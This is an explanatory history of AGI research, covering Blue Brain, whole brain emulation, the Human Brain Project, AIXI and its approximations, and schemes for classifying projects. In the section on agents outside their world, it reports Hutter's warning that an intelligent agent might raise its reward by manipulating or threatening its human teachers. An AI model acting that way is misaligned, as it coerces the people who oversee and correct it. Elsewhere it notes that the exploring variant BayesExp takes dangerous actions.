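This jump is the start of a nerve impulse. The conductances depend on the voltage, and further equations describe how. A small rise in voltage opens some sodium channels, which raises the voltage further and opens more of them. Soon these channels close and more potassium channels open, which brings the voltage back down. Meanwhile, current has flowed into the next compartment and set off the same process there. The computer calculates these changes over a fraction of a millisecond, updates every compartment and repeats.

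*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of what it would take to copy a human brain, cites an estimate that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations need about 1,200 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. A much simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich produces a similar range of firing patterns with 13. The detailed approach must also repeat its calculations for each compartment into which it divides a neuron, and a single neuron can have up to 10,000 compartments.

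Markram thought in 2006 that Blue Gene could simulate up to 100,000 detailed neurons, and that a human brain would need about a million times more computing power. He expected better software to cut this requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000, reprogrammable chips by up to 100, and purpose-built chips by another 10 to 100. Multiplied together, these reductions come to between 100,000 and 10 million, which is why he wrote that simulating a human brain could be possible in principle with existing technology. This would require achieving all the reductions and combining them in one system. To run as fast as a living brain, the simulation would also need about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, more than 50 million times Blue Gene's peak speed.

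### What the 2015 model reproduced

The 2015 model contained about 31,000 neurons, 8 million connections and 37 million synapses. It had about the same volume as the column planned in 2006, 0.29 cubic millimetres, but three times as many neurons. Published counts for this kind of tissue ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000. Markram could fairly claim this correction as a benefit of building the model, because separate experiments had missed the mistake. The mistake also shows how uncertain even the most basic measurements were.

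The most convincing test varied the calcium level. The team joined seven columns into a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons and gave it the calcium level experimenters normally use in a dish. The neurons fired together in bursts about once a second, as they do in real slices. When the team lowered the calcium to roughly the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. Because the simulation came first in this case, the team could not have adjusted it to fit the recordings.

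The model also offers an explanation. When calcium falls, excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, weaken more than inhibitory ones. In the high-calcium model, a single impulse in as few as four incoming fibres set off a wave of activity through the whole tissue. In the low-calcium model, the response stayed local and grew with the number of fibres, which would make it much easier for an animal to feel where something had touched it.

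Markram and colleagues report that the model reproduced these and other experiments "without parameter tuning", meaning that they did not adjust the circuit to make its overall activity match the experiments. They had adjusted some of its parts beforehand. For example, they raised the strengths of excitatory connections about threefold because the published values gave responses that were too weak. They had good reason to do this, since the standard way of measuring these strengths has a known error and other researchers had found a similar shortfall.

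### Was Blue Brain an AGI project?

Markram's stated aims were mostly scientific. In 2006 he wrote that he wanted to simulate mammal brains accurately and "ultimately, to study the steps involved in the emergence of biological intelligence". His list of possible benefits included finding out what each type of ion channel does, locating the weak points that lead to brain disease, and testing treatments. The last item was circuit designs for "intelligence devices in industry".

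But he also compared the project with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He thought such programs had only "linear intelligence", since they apply more and more if-then rules without any change in the quality of what they do. He wrote that Blue Brain's processors would act like neurons, "allowing a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge". This expectation went well beyond using the simulation to study disease.

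IBM went further still in the title of a brochure, which credited EPFL with the "first biologically accurate, functional model of the human brain". Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains* reports that in its trial runs the machine had simulated a single column from a two-week-old rat. Early in the project, Markram told an audience at Boston University that the rat column would take up to two more years, and in 2009 he forecast an artificial human brain within ten years.

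Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute included Blue Brain in his 2017 survey of AGI projects. That makes sense for a survey concerned with risk, which has to consider what a complete copy of a brain could do as well as why its makers wanted it. But "AGI project" is a poor description of what the staff in Lausanne were doing. They did not give the model problems to solve or plan how to teach it, the way Goertzel did for Novamente. General intelligence would have been a by-product of success on a scale that the project never reached.

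### How it differed from whole brain emulation

People often confused Blue Brain with whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy one particular brain in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom's study of this proposal grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They use "simulation" for a model that has only some of a system's relevant properties and "emulation" for one that has them all. Their roadmap would begin with scanning a whole brain. Software would then turn the scan into a model of every neuron and synapse, and a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

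They argue that engineers could do this without understanding how the brain thinks. They would need to know what the parts are, how these connect and how each responds to its neighbours. Thinking should then follow, as it does in the original. The roadmap measures progress by a series of levels:

| Level | What the copy must achieve |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A list of the brain's parts and a complete scan, combined in a database |
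| 3 | Basic activity typical of the species, such as that of deep sleep |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Activity and behaviour recognisable as those of one particular brain |
| 6 | Filling a person's role in society, having conscious experience, or being the same person |

Blue Brain produced something like level 3, but only for a tiny piece of tissue. Its method could not lead to level 5, because it combined measurements from many rats and drew individual cells and synapses from statistical distributions. If memories depend on the exact pattern and strength of a person's synapses, as most neuroscientists believe, a brain with average connections would not contain any particular person's memories. The project's closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, accepts that its models "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain".

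This matters less for AGI than for people who hope to survive as software. A generic human brain at level 4 would start without any particular person's memories but could learn, and that would be enough for general intelligence.

Both projects depended on the assumption that, below some scale, the brain's finer workings matter only through their overall effect. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that copying a brain is feasible only if this is true. Computers meet this condition, since a programmer can imitate an old machine by reproducing what it does to its stored bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent water doesn't meet it, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that emulating a brain would require a level of detail between simple firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside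 each cell. Blue Brain's electrical compartments fall in the middle of that range. They were a reasonable choice, though the poll is not evidence that they were the right one.

Models with simple neurons and accurate wiring have since done better than Markram's argument would suggest. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an entire fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated it with point neurons and correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. A fly's brain is very different from a rat's, but this model connected taste to movement, which Blue Brain's column could not do. A group at Carboncopies is now updating the 2008 roadmap.

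### Missing data, no behaviour and no learning

The first critics thought the project was premature. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, quotes the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, who said Blue Brain was "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Markram replied that he wanted to build a model precisely because nobody understood the brain, and that building something is the best way to find out how it works. Lehrer thought events had mostly proved the sceptics wrong, since the team had a working column in less than two years. But a working column doesn't show that the mind can be modelled, which is what Sejnowski doubted.

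A more specific objection is that most of the necessary measurements did not exist. Nobody had measured the strength of the vast majority of the 1,941 kinds of connection between neuron types in the 2015 model, so the team used averages for broad classes. When they checked ten kinds that they had not used to set these values, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.6, which is much better than guessing but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

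Markram answered that the parts of a brain constrain one another, so a modeller can infer many missing values from known ones. He also argued that experimenters can use a draft model to see which measurements they need most. The new count of neurons supports him. But a detailed model has a great many values to set. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this is a common weakness of biologically realistic models. It weakens Markram's case against simple models, because a detailed model can also give the right result for the wrong reasons.

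The model also had no behaviour, since it had no senses, muscles or task to perform. Markram and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the synapses on the column's neurons come from cells outside it, and almost all of those cells were missing. A slice in a dish has no behaviour either, so comparing the model with one is fair for neuroscience. But many circuits might burst once a second in a dish, and only some would help an animal recognise food or find its way home.

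The 2015 model also couldn't learn. Markram's 2006 plan included rules for lasting changes in the synapses, but the 2015 model included only the brief changes that follow repeated firing. Without lasting changes, a circuit can't acquire a skill or remember an event, so nobody could have tested the model for general intelligence, even on a very small scale. Later work at Blue Brain added a rule for lasting changes.

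Some critics also doubted that a perfect copy would explain anything, since it would be as complicated as the brain. The best reply is that researchers can learn from a model without understanding all of it, because it allows experiments that are impossible in an animal. The 2015 team silenced one layer or type of cell at a time throughout the simulated tissue. Silencing the upper layers made the remaining neurons fire more in step, and silencing the deeper layers had the opposite effect.

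### The quarrel over the "cat-scale" simulation

In November 2009 another group at IBM, led by Dharmendra Modha in California, announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and about 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. The model filled the 144 terabytes of memory of a much larger Blue Gene machine. Modha's group could simulate so many neurons because it treated each one as a point.

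Markram wrote an angry letter to a senior IBM executive and copied it to journalists. He called the claim a hoax and a publicity stunt, and said that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points. Real neurons have branches and many kinds of ion channel, and Modha's model left out nearly all of this detail. IBM, which had supplied Markram's own computer, stood by Modha's work.

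Markram was right that the number of neurons alone does not make a cat's brain. Modha's network did not have a cat's measured wiring, and it did nothing that a cat does. However, Modha's group did achieve the size they announced. Apart from a joke about the cat being out of the bag, their paper's title described only cortical simulations with a certain number of neurons and synapses. Markram's column couldn't do anything that a rat does either. Markram and Modha disagreed about which details a brain needs to think, and neither simulation could settle this because neither could think. Modha's group went on to design computer chips based on simple firing neurons, for which low power consumption mattered more than biological accuracy.

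### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's much larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of its flagship research programmes. It was to run for ten years and cost about €1 billion, and its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain. Blue Brain continued as a separate Swiss project and contributed its methods to the new programme.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred more signed it later. They thought a simulation of the whole brain was premature and the project's approach was too narrow. They also objected to the project's management, especially after its leaders dropped a group of cognition researchers from the core programme. The signatories threatened to boycott the project unless an independent review led to changes.

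A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015. The project replaced the three-person executive committee to which Markram belonged, restored research on cognition and put more emphasis on shared data and software. The critics doubted that anyone knew enough to make one huge simulation the centre of European brain research, though not all of them opposed simulation itself. They were probably right, given how many values the rat column's builders had to fill in by rule.

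The Human Brain Project cost about €600 million and ended in September 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain. Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion* credits it with over 3,000 publications and more than 160 free digital tools. EBRAINS, the project's successor, provides brain atlases, data and simulation software to researchers. Its *Independent expert report* says outside experts found that the project had significantly advanced neuroscience. Their verdict is compatible with the protest, because the useful results came largely from the broader programme that the protesters had wanted.

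### What Blue Brain handed on

Blue Brain closed in December 2024 after almost twenty years, with the Swiss government having paid for most of it. By then, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources*, it had employed more than 350 people and modelled 70 million neurons with 88 billion synapses. That is 7,000 times the number of neurons in the first target, but only about 1/1,200 of the number in a human brain.

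The closing statement declares "mission accomplished" and defines the mission as overcoming most of the obstacles to building models of mouse brains semi-automatically. These models are detailed for most parts of the brain and simplified for the parts scientists know less about. The claim is plausible by this definition, but the achievement is much smaller than what Markram expected in 2006, which was detailed models of mammalian brains, "including that of man", in the near future. Noah Hutton, who filmed the project over ten years for his documentary *In Silico*, made its shifting goals one of his main subjects.

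The software is perhaps the most lasting result. In March 2025 the Open Brain Institute (2025) opened as a non-profit to make Blue Brain's 18 million lines of code available through virtual laboratories, where researchers can build simulated brain tissue, change it and run experiments on it.

Two papers published in January 2026 describe a far larger model, with about 4.2 million neurons, of the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, tested how much of the wiring they could infer from the shapes and positions of the neurons. Inference worked for one major class of inhibitory neuron, but two others need additional rules. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, reproduced a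 range of laboratory experiments without changing the model's settings between them. They also tried a version whose wiring followed patterns seen under electron microscopes. The critics were therefore partly right about the missing data, and new measurements were needed to show where the inferred wiring was wrong.

Markram also founded a company, inait, which works with the Open Brain Institute. A publicity notice describes inait as delivering "adaptive generalizable intelligence" to industry. This is closer to the language of AGI than Blue Brain's closing statement, which lists achievements in databases, modelling methods, supercomputer software and neuroscience.

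## AIXI: defining the ideal agent mathematically

Blue Brain's staff started from measurements of brain tissue. Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, at the AI research institute IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, instead wanted to define perfect general intelligence mathematically first, and then find ways to approximate it on real computers. Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, was Hutter's doctoral student.

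In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AI lacked a precise definition of the problem it was trying to solve. With unlimited computing power, a program could easily play perfect chess by checking every line of play, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard because nobody had stated precisely what the program should calculate. Hutter proposed an ideal agent, AIXI, to supply that definition.

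### Every possible world as a program

In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the board, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Almost any task fits this scheme if someone can arrange for the rewards to follow success.

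An agent that knew how its environment worked could calculate the best action. AIXI lacks that knowledge, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and drops those that contradict what has happened so far. It weights the remaining programs by length, halving the weight for each extra bit, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

AIXI relies on a version of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are preferable. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates the rule with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everybody continues with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. Both continuations fit the data, so people choose the simpler one. Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a general method of prediction in the 1960s, and Hutter later extended it to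 an agent whose actions affect what happens next.

### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
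- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward in the cycle shown by the subscript.
- q is a program that simulates an environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is the reference machine, a general-purpose computer that runs q on the agent's actions and outputs the observations and rewards.
- Each Σ before the bracket adds up the results for every possible observation and reward. Each max assumes the best action at that point, and arg max returns the action itself.

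The last sum gives the total weight of all the programs that would produce one history, from the first cycle to the last. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come in that history. The alternating sums and maximums then work back from the end of the agent's life to the present choice.

Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the agent treats it as 80% likely and the other as 20% likely. Under both programs, pressing the left button always gives a reward of 1. Pressing the right button gives no reward under the shorter program and a reward of 3 under the longer one. With one cycle left, the right button has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent presses the left one.

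With ten cycles left, pressing left every time earns 10. Trying the right button once reveals which program is correct. If the longer program is correct, the agent earns 3 in each of the ten cycles, or 30 in total. Otherwise it earns nothing in the first cycle and 9 over the rest. The weighted average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, so the agent tries the right button. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to gain more reward than exploring gives up, without a separate rule for curiosity.

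Unlike Cyc and NARS, which are based on logic, AIXI has no logic built in. Hutter expects it to learn logical reasoning, creativity and most other mental abilities if they help it collect reward, but he acknowledges that most of these claims still need proof.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To find the weights, a computer would have to run every program and check which ones reproduce the agent's history. A program that has output nothing after a billion steps might produce output on the next step or might run forever without producing any, and there is no general method for determining which. Running more programs for longer improves the estimates, but a computer can't calculate how close they are to the true weights.

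Hutter's AIXItl avoids this difficulty by considering only programs of up to l bits and running each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward will follow. A program could always get its action chosen by overestimating the reward, so AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to a set length and admits only programs proven never to overestimate. In each cycle, it runs the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

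The running time per cycle is on the order of t · 2^l. A length limit of 100 bits, enough for about 12 letters of ordinary text, allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years for one cycle. The search for proofs usually takes even longer. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that can justify its choices with provable estimates. This result does not cover a program that drives a car superbly but lacks such a proof.

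Hutter deliberately treated learning from few observations and learning with few calculations as separate problems, and considered this separation one of the article's main insights. One odd result is that AIXI, given an encrypted message and the public key, could decode the message almost at once, because it has unlimited computation. By Wang's definition, AIXI leaves out half of what a theory of intelligence has to explain, because it doesn't account for limited resources. AIXItl has limited resources, but it doesn't supply the missing half because it handles those limits by trying everything within them.

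### OOPS and the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2002), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, presented a more practical search method, OOPS. It looks for programs that solve a series of problems and can reuse earlier solutions as parts of new ones. It divides its time among candidate programs according to their prior probability. By the definition in Schmidhuber's *The New AI*, an ideal search of this kind would need at most 1,000 seconds to find a solution that had a probability of 1 in 100 and took 10 seconds to create and test. Hutter reports that OOPS learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks.

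OOPS has to test its candidates, but it can't test how much reward a way of behaving will earn over a lifetime. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* proposes using proofs instead. As he explains in a survey of the field, *2006* (2007), the machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own program, its goal and whatever it knows about its environment. It searches for a proof that a particular change to its program would help it reach the goal, and makes the change only if it finds one. It can even replace the part of its program that searches for proofs.

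Requiring proof protects the machine from harmful changes, but would probably also block most useful ones. Programmers usually improve software by testing it, and can rarely prove that a change will help in a world they only partly understand.

### Scoring any agent

Legg and Hutter used the same weighting to define a score for intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score Υ is the weighted sum of these expected rewards over every computable environment, and AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A simple program that remembers which action has earned the most reward so far would score higher.

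The measure favours sensible choices over lucky ones. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to a series of $10 notes, asking "Yes or No?" each time. The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". A sensible player has learned to say yes by the thirteenth note, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

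*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. The weights also fall steeply. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe counts about 10³⁰ times less, so driving, conversation and science would hardly affect the total. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms. A small gap would be a strange result for a measure of general intelligence, though they could reply that human abilities are more specialised than people think.

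### From noughts and crosses to Pac-Man

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) described the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. The agent replaced AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller set of models. In the paper's tests, these models predicted the next bit of experience from at most the 96 most recent bits. The agent sampled possible futures at random, usually a few hundred or a few thousand for each move, instead of examining every one.

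In one test, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door to the gold and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door more likely to have the gold would lose 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, the chance of choosing correctly is 97%, and opening the door gains about 6.7 points on average. The agent had to learn all this by trial and error, without being told what a door or a tiger was.

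The agent reached near-optimal play on eight small problems, including these four:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with hidden cheese | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger and gold | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |

The hardest test was a reduced version of Pac-Man, in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. It sensed the walls around it, any food or ghosts in a straight line from it, and the smell of nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them edible, and it sometimes moved erratically in empty corridors.

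Hutter wrote in 2012 that results like these had finally answered the complaint that his work was only theory. They showed one learning method handling quite different problems without knowing the rules, which was more than Novamente or Adaptive A.I. had documented. However, the experimenters adjusted the length of the agent's memory and how far it looked ahead to suit each problem. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could not realistically handle real images or sound. Calculating when exploration was worthwhile, as AIXI does, also took too much computation, so they made the agent explore by sometimes acting at random. In the Pac-Man run, more than a third of its moves were still random after 100,000 cycles.

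### Does the choice of machine matter?

A program that takes 10 bits on one reference machine may take 60 on another, so AIXI's weights depend on which machine its designer chooses. For pure prediction, a poor choice causes only a limited number of extra errors, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for the other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such limit holds for an agent that acts.

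The choice of universal Turing machine, which sets AIXI's prior weights, can make the agent dogmatic. For any routine, such as sitting still, some machine gives about 99% of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives no further reward once it stops. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI then expects at most about 0.01 from breaking the routine. If it expects 0.02 from sitting still, it will keep sitting still and never discover that moving would not end its rewards. A suitable machine can also give a policy of doing nothing almost the highest possible intelligence score.

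One reply is that such machines are unnatural, and designers could insist on one that is easy to translate to and from an ordinary machine. But somebody would still have to choose the ordinary machine, and Markus Müller's attempt to find a neutral one mathematically failed. A more useful remedy is to make the agent explore more. A variant called BayesExp eventually does as well on average as its situation allows, whichever machine its designer chooses. To do this, it takes actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap, where even the best possible result is poor.

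Leike and Hutter also undermined an earlier proof that AIXI was "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They showed that every agent has this property, even one that repeats the same action forever. Wherever two agents would act differently, some computable world gives the first full reward from then on and the second none, so the second can't be at least as good everywhere.

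Two results about AIXI still hold. It has the highest average reward under its own weights, which is nearly true by definition, and it learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a standard. This is a much weaker claim than Hutter made in 2003, when he described AIXI as a universal theory "without adjustable parameters".

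### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. A robot, by contrast, is part of its world, and somebody can unplug the computer that controls it. AIXI can't represent itself as part of its world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. For the same reason, it can't correctly model another AIXI.

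Hutter had raised a practical version of this problem in 2003. A robot that starts with no knowledge may work perfectly until its battery runs out, before it has had a chance to learn about recharging. He thought such a robot would need some built-in skills to survive. He also warned that an intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers.

An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version can fail when an adversary chooses the agent's actions and the environment repeats the last one. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in worlds without randomness. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause the failure by itself.

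Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) found a more thorough solution. They gave both agents and environments access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what machines with access to it will do. An agent can then consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related theory for many agents learning about one another. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than collecting reward, and *Quantum AIXI* (2025) adapts it to quantum information.

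### From Lugano to DeepMind

Legg completed his doctorate in 2008 and founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He was already known for his forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He kept working on the universal intelligence measure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) attempts to turn it into a practical test and gives DeepMind as Legg's address. Joel Veness and David Silver, who helped write the Pac-Man paper, later joined the company, as did several of Schmidhuber's former students and eventually Hutter.

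In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and thought that a variant of the Pac-Man agent might do it. DeepMind soon came close. In 2013 it presented a system that learned seven Atari games from screen images, and by 2015 a later version had learned 49. The system learned from reward, and DeepMind judged it by how many games one algorithm could master, much as Legg and Hutter had proposed.

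DeepMind kept the Lugano group's way of stating the problem but largely replaced its way of solving it. DeepMind's system used a deep neural network to estimate the value of each action directly from the image, and it didn't weigh programs by their length. The tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's later Go program, didn't come from AIXI either, since Veness and colleagues had adapted their own search from a method already successful in Go.

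### Prediction, compression and language models

Hutter's idea about compression is closer to later AI than his agents are. In 2006 he started a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, because he believed that good compression requires understanding. If a program gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2, an ideal code can store that symbol in 1 bit, and if it gives a probability of 1/1,024, the code needs 10 bits, so better prediction makes a smaller file. The first stage of training a language model also reduces the average number of bits needed to store the next piece of text.

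*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, describes this training as a limited approximation to universal compression. It cites theoretical work from 2023 and 2026 suggesting that a good enough predictor could perform most of AIXI's functions, with planning and decision-making added. It also places AIXI at the upper end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence.

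The connection is only a weak reason to think that current methods could go a long way, because a method can approach the ideal with unlimited data and computing power and still be far too slow with any realistic amount. Genewein and colleagues accept that the argument is inconclusive and that AIXI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. They also find that current models remain weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and they leave open how far training with rewards teaches a model to plan.

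## How the projects were classified and compared at the time

People who surveyed the field in the 2000s sorted the projects by technique, by which aspect of the mind they copied, and by what their builders thought AI was missing. It isn't obvious what a survey should compare when the projects include both a formula (AIXI) and a simulated piece of rat brain (Blue Brain). Most of these surveyors were also building their own systems.

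### Eight families of technique

Pennachin and Goertzel sorted projects by technique, using families that also cover narrow AI:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Symbolic | General Problem Solver, Cyc, Soar, ACT-R |
| Symbolic, with probability or uncertainty | Bayesian networks, NARS |
| Neural networks | Grossberg's models of brain regions, Adaptive A.I. |
| Evolutionary | Holland's classifier systems, CAM-Brain |
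| Artificial life | Creatures, Network Tierra |
| Program search | AIXI, OOPS |
| Embedded | None given |
| Integrative | Novamente |

Artificial life means letting simulated organisms evolve and interact in the hope that intelligence will eventually appear. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this approach was still basically a dream. Steve Grand's Creatures was a computer game, and Tom Ray's Network Tierra seemed to have stalled after evolving simple many-celled organisms.

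The families overlap. CAM-Brain, Hugo de Garis's plan to evolve thousands of small neural networks in special hardware and join them into an artificial brain, belongs in two rows. Novamente also used evolution. Two chapters in Pennachin and Goertzel's own book, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Hoyes, fitted none of the families because each started from a new theory of human intelligence rather than an existing technique.

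Classifying projects by technique shows which methods they need but reveals little about their aims. Cyc and ACT-R are both symbolic, but Cyc's staff wanted to give a program the knowledge that everybody has, while ACT-R's builders wanted to predict how many milliseconds a person takes to remember a fact.

### Wang's grid

In a talk in Shanghai in June 2007, Wang sorted projects by their aims as well as their methods. Wang thought that all AGI researchers take the human mind as their model but copy different things from it:

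- **Structure:** the brain's physical organisation.
- **Behaviour:** what people do, including their mistakes.
- **Capability:** the ability to solve practical problems that so far only people can solve.
- **Function:** a set of mental abilities such as memory, planning and learning.
- **Principle:** a general rule that makes thinking rational.

The other half of the scheme describes how a team builds its system. A hybrid project develops separate functions with different techniques and then connects them. An integrated project designs the overall architecture first and then fills in the modules. A unified project starts with one technique and extends it. Wang's grid looked like this:

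| What the project copies | Unified | Integrated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | HTM, CAM-Brain | – | – |
| Behaviour | ACT-R | – | – |
| Capability | Cyc | – | – |
| Function | Soar, Cog, SNePS | Novamente, LIDA, Polyscheme | – |
| Principle | NARS, AIXI, OSCAR | – | – |

The grid includes four projects not yet described. OSCAR, by the philosopher John Pollock, drew reasonable conclusions that it could withdraw if it learned more. Polyscheme, by Nicholas Cassimatis, combined several ways of representing and solving a problem. Cog, built by Rodney Brooks's group at MIT, was a humanoid robot with arms and a head but no legs. SNePS, from Stuart Shapiro's group in Buffalo, was a logic-based system that could reason about its own statements. Joshua Blue, Sam Adams's project at IBM, isn't in the grid. It used ideas from evolution and the study of complex systems to simulate a mind.

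In this scheme, ACT-R is under behaviour because its builders judge it by how closely its response times match people's. Cyc is under capability because it was built to answer questions that require common sense, and it is unified because everything in it depends on one knowledge base. NARS is under principle because Wang defines intelligence by a single rule, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and it is unified because it uses one logic for all reasoning and learning.

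Other placements are harder to defend. Cog's builders described it as bringing the many subfields of AI together on one platform, which sounds more like an integrated project than a unified one. In the version updated in February 2026, Wang now classes Soar and ACT-R as integrated and has moved LIDA from function to behaviour. Soar had gained several new kinds of memory by then, which explains its move. But ACT-R already had separate modules in 2004, so Wang's interpretation of it probably changed more than the system did.

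The hybrid column is empty in both versions. Some recent systems would fit there, such as language models that use separately built search engines and calculators, or CogRec, which combines Soar with a language model.

### Do the goals lead to the same place?

Wang argued that the five goals are like trails to different summits and that a project shouldn't mix them. If he is right, the failure of a brain simulation is not evidence about whether a logic-based system will work, and nobody can rank the projects on a single scale.

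In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2008) disagreed "vehemently" and compared researchers who pursue only one of these goals to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and think it is the whole animal. He wanted projects to keep one definition of intelligence but take ideas from all the others. He also wanted to replace "function" with "architecture of mind", and thought that Cyc arguably belonged under principle. Cyc can be classified either way, depending on whether one considers its purpose or how it reasoned.

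Language models give Waser's side some support. Wang's 2026 grid lists ChatGPT under behaviour, and such models do begin by learning to imitate human writing. But they have also gained considerable problem-solving capability and functions such as planning, so at least some of the approaches converge. Wang could reply that later training rewards the models for solving problems, which is a different goal from imitation.

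### Other ways to divide the field

In *Four Paths to AI*, Connell and Livingston (2007) grouped projects by what their builders thought was missing. People who wanted a "silver bullet" thought most of the technology existed and needed one more mechanism, such as a better logic or a body. People who emphasised "core values" thought the rest would follow from the right organising principle, such as emotion or self-awareness. Supporters of "emergence" thought the ingredients were known and a system needed more of them. "Emulation" meant copying something that already thinks, including its faults, without first understanding how it works.

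Blue Brain is their example of emulating nerve cells, and Cog is their example of emergence, because its builders tried to put everything they knew into one robot. The same classification cites Hawkins's *On Intelligence* under core values, for the principle of hierarchy, whereas Wang put Hawkins's HTM among the projects that copy the brain's structure. Both choices make sense, since Hawkins took a principle from the brain and left out most of its biology.

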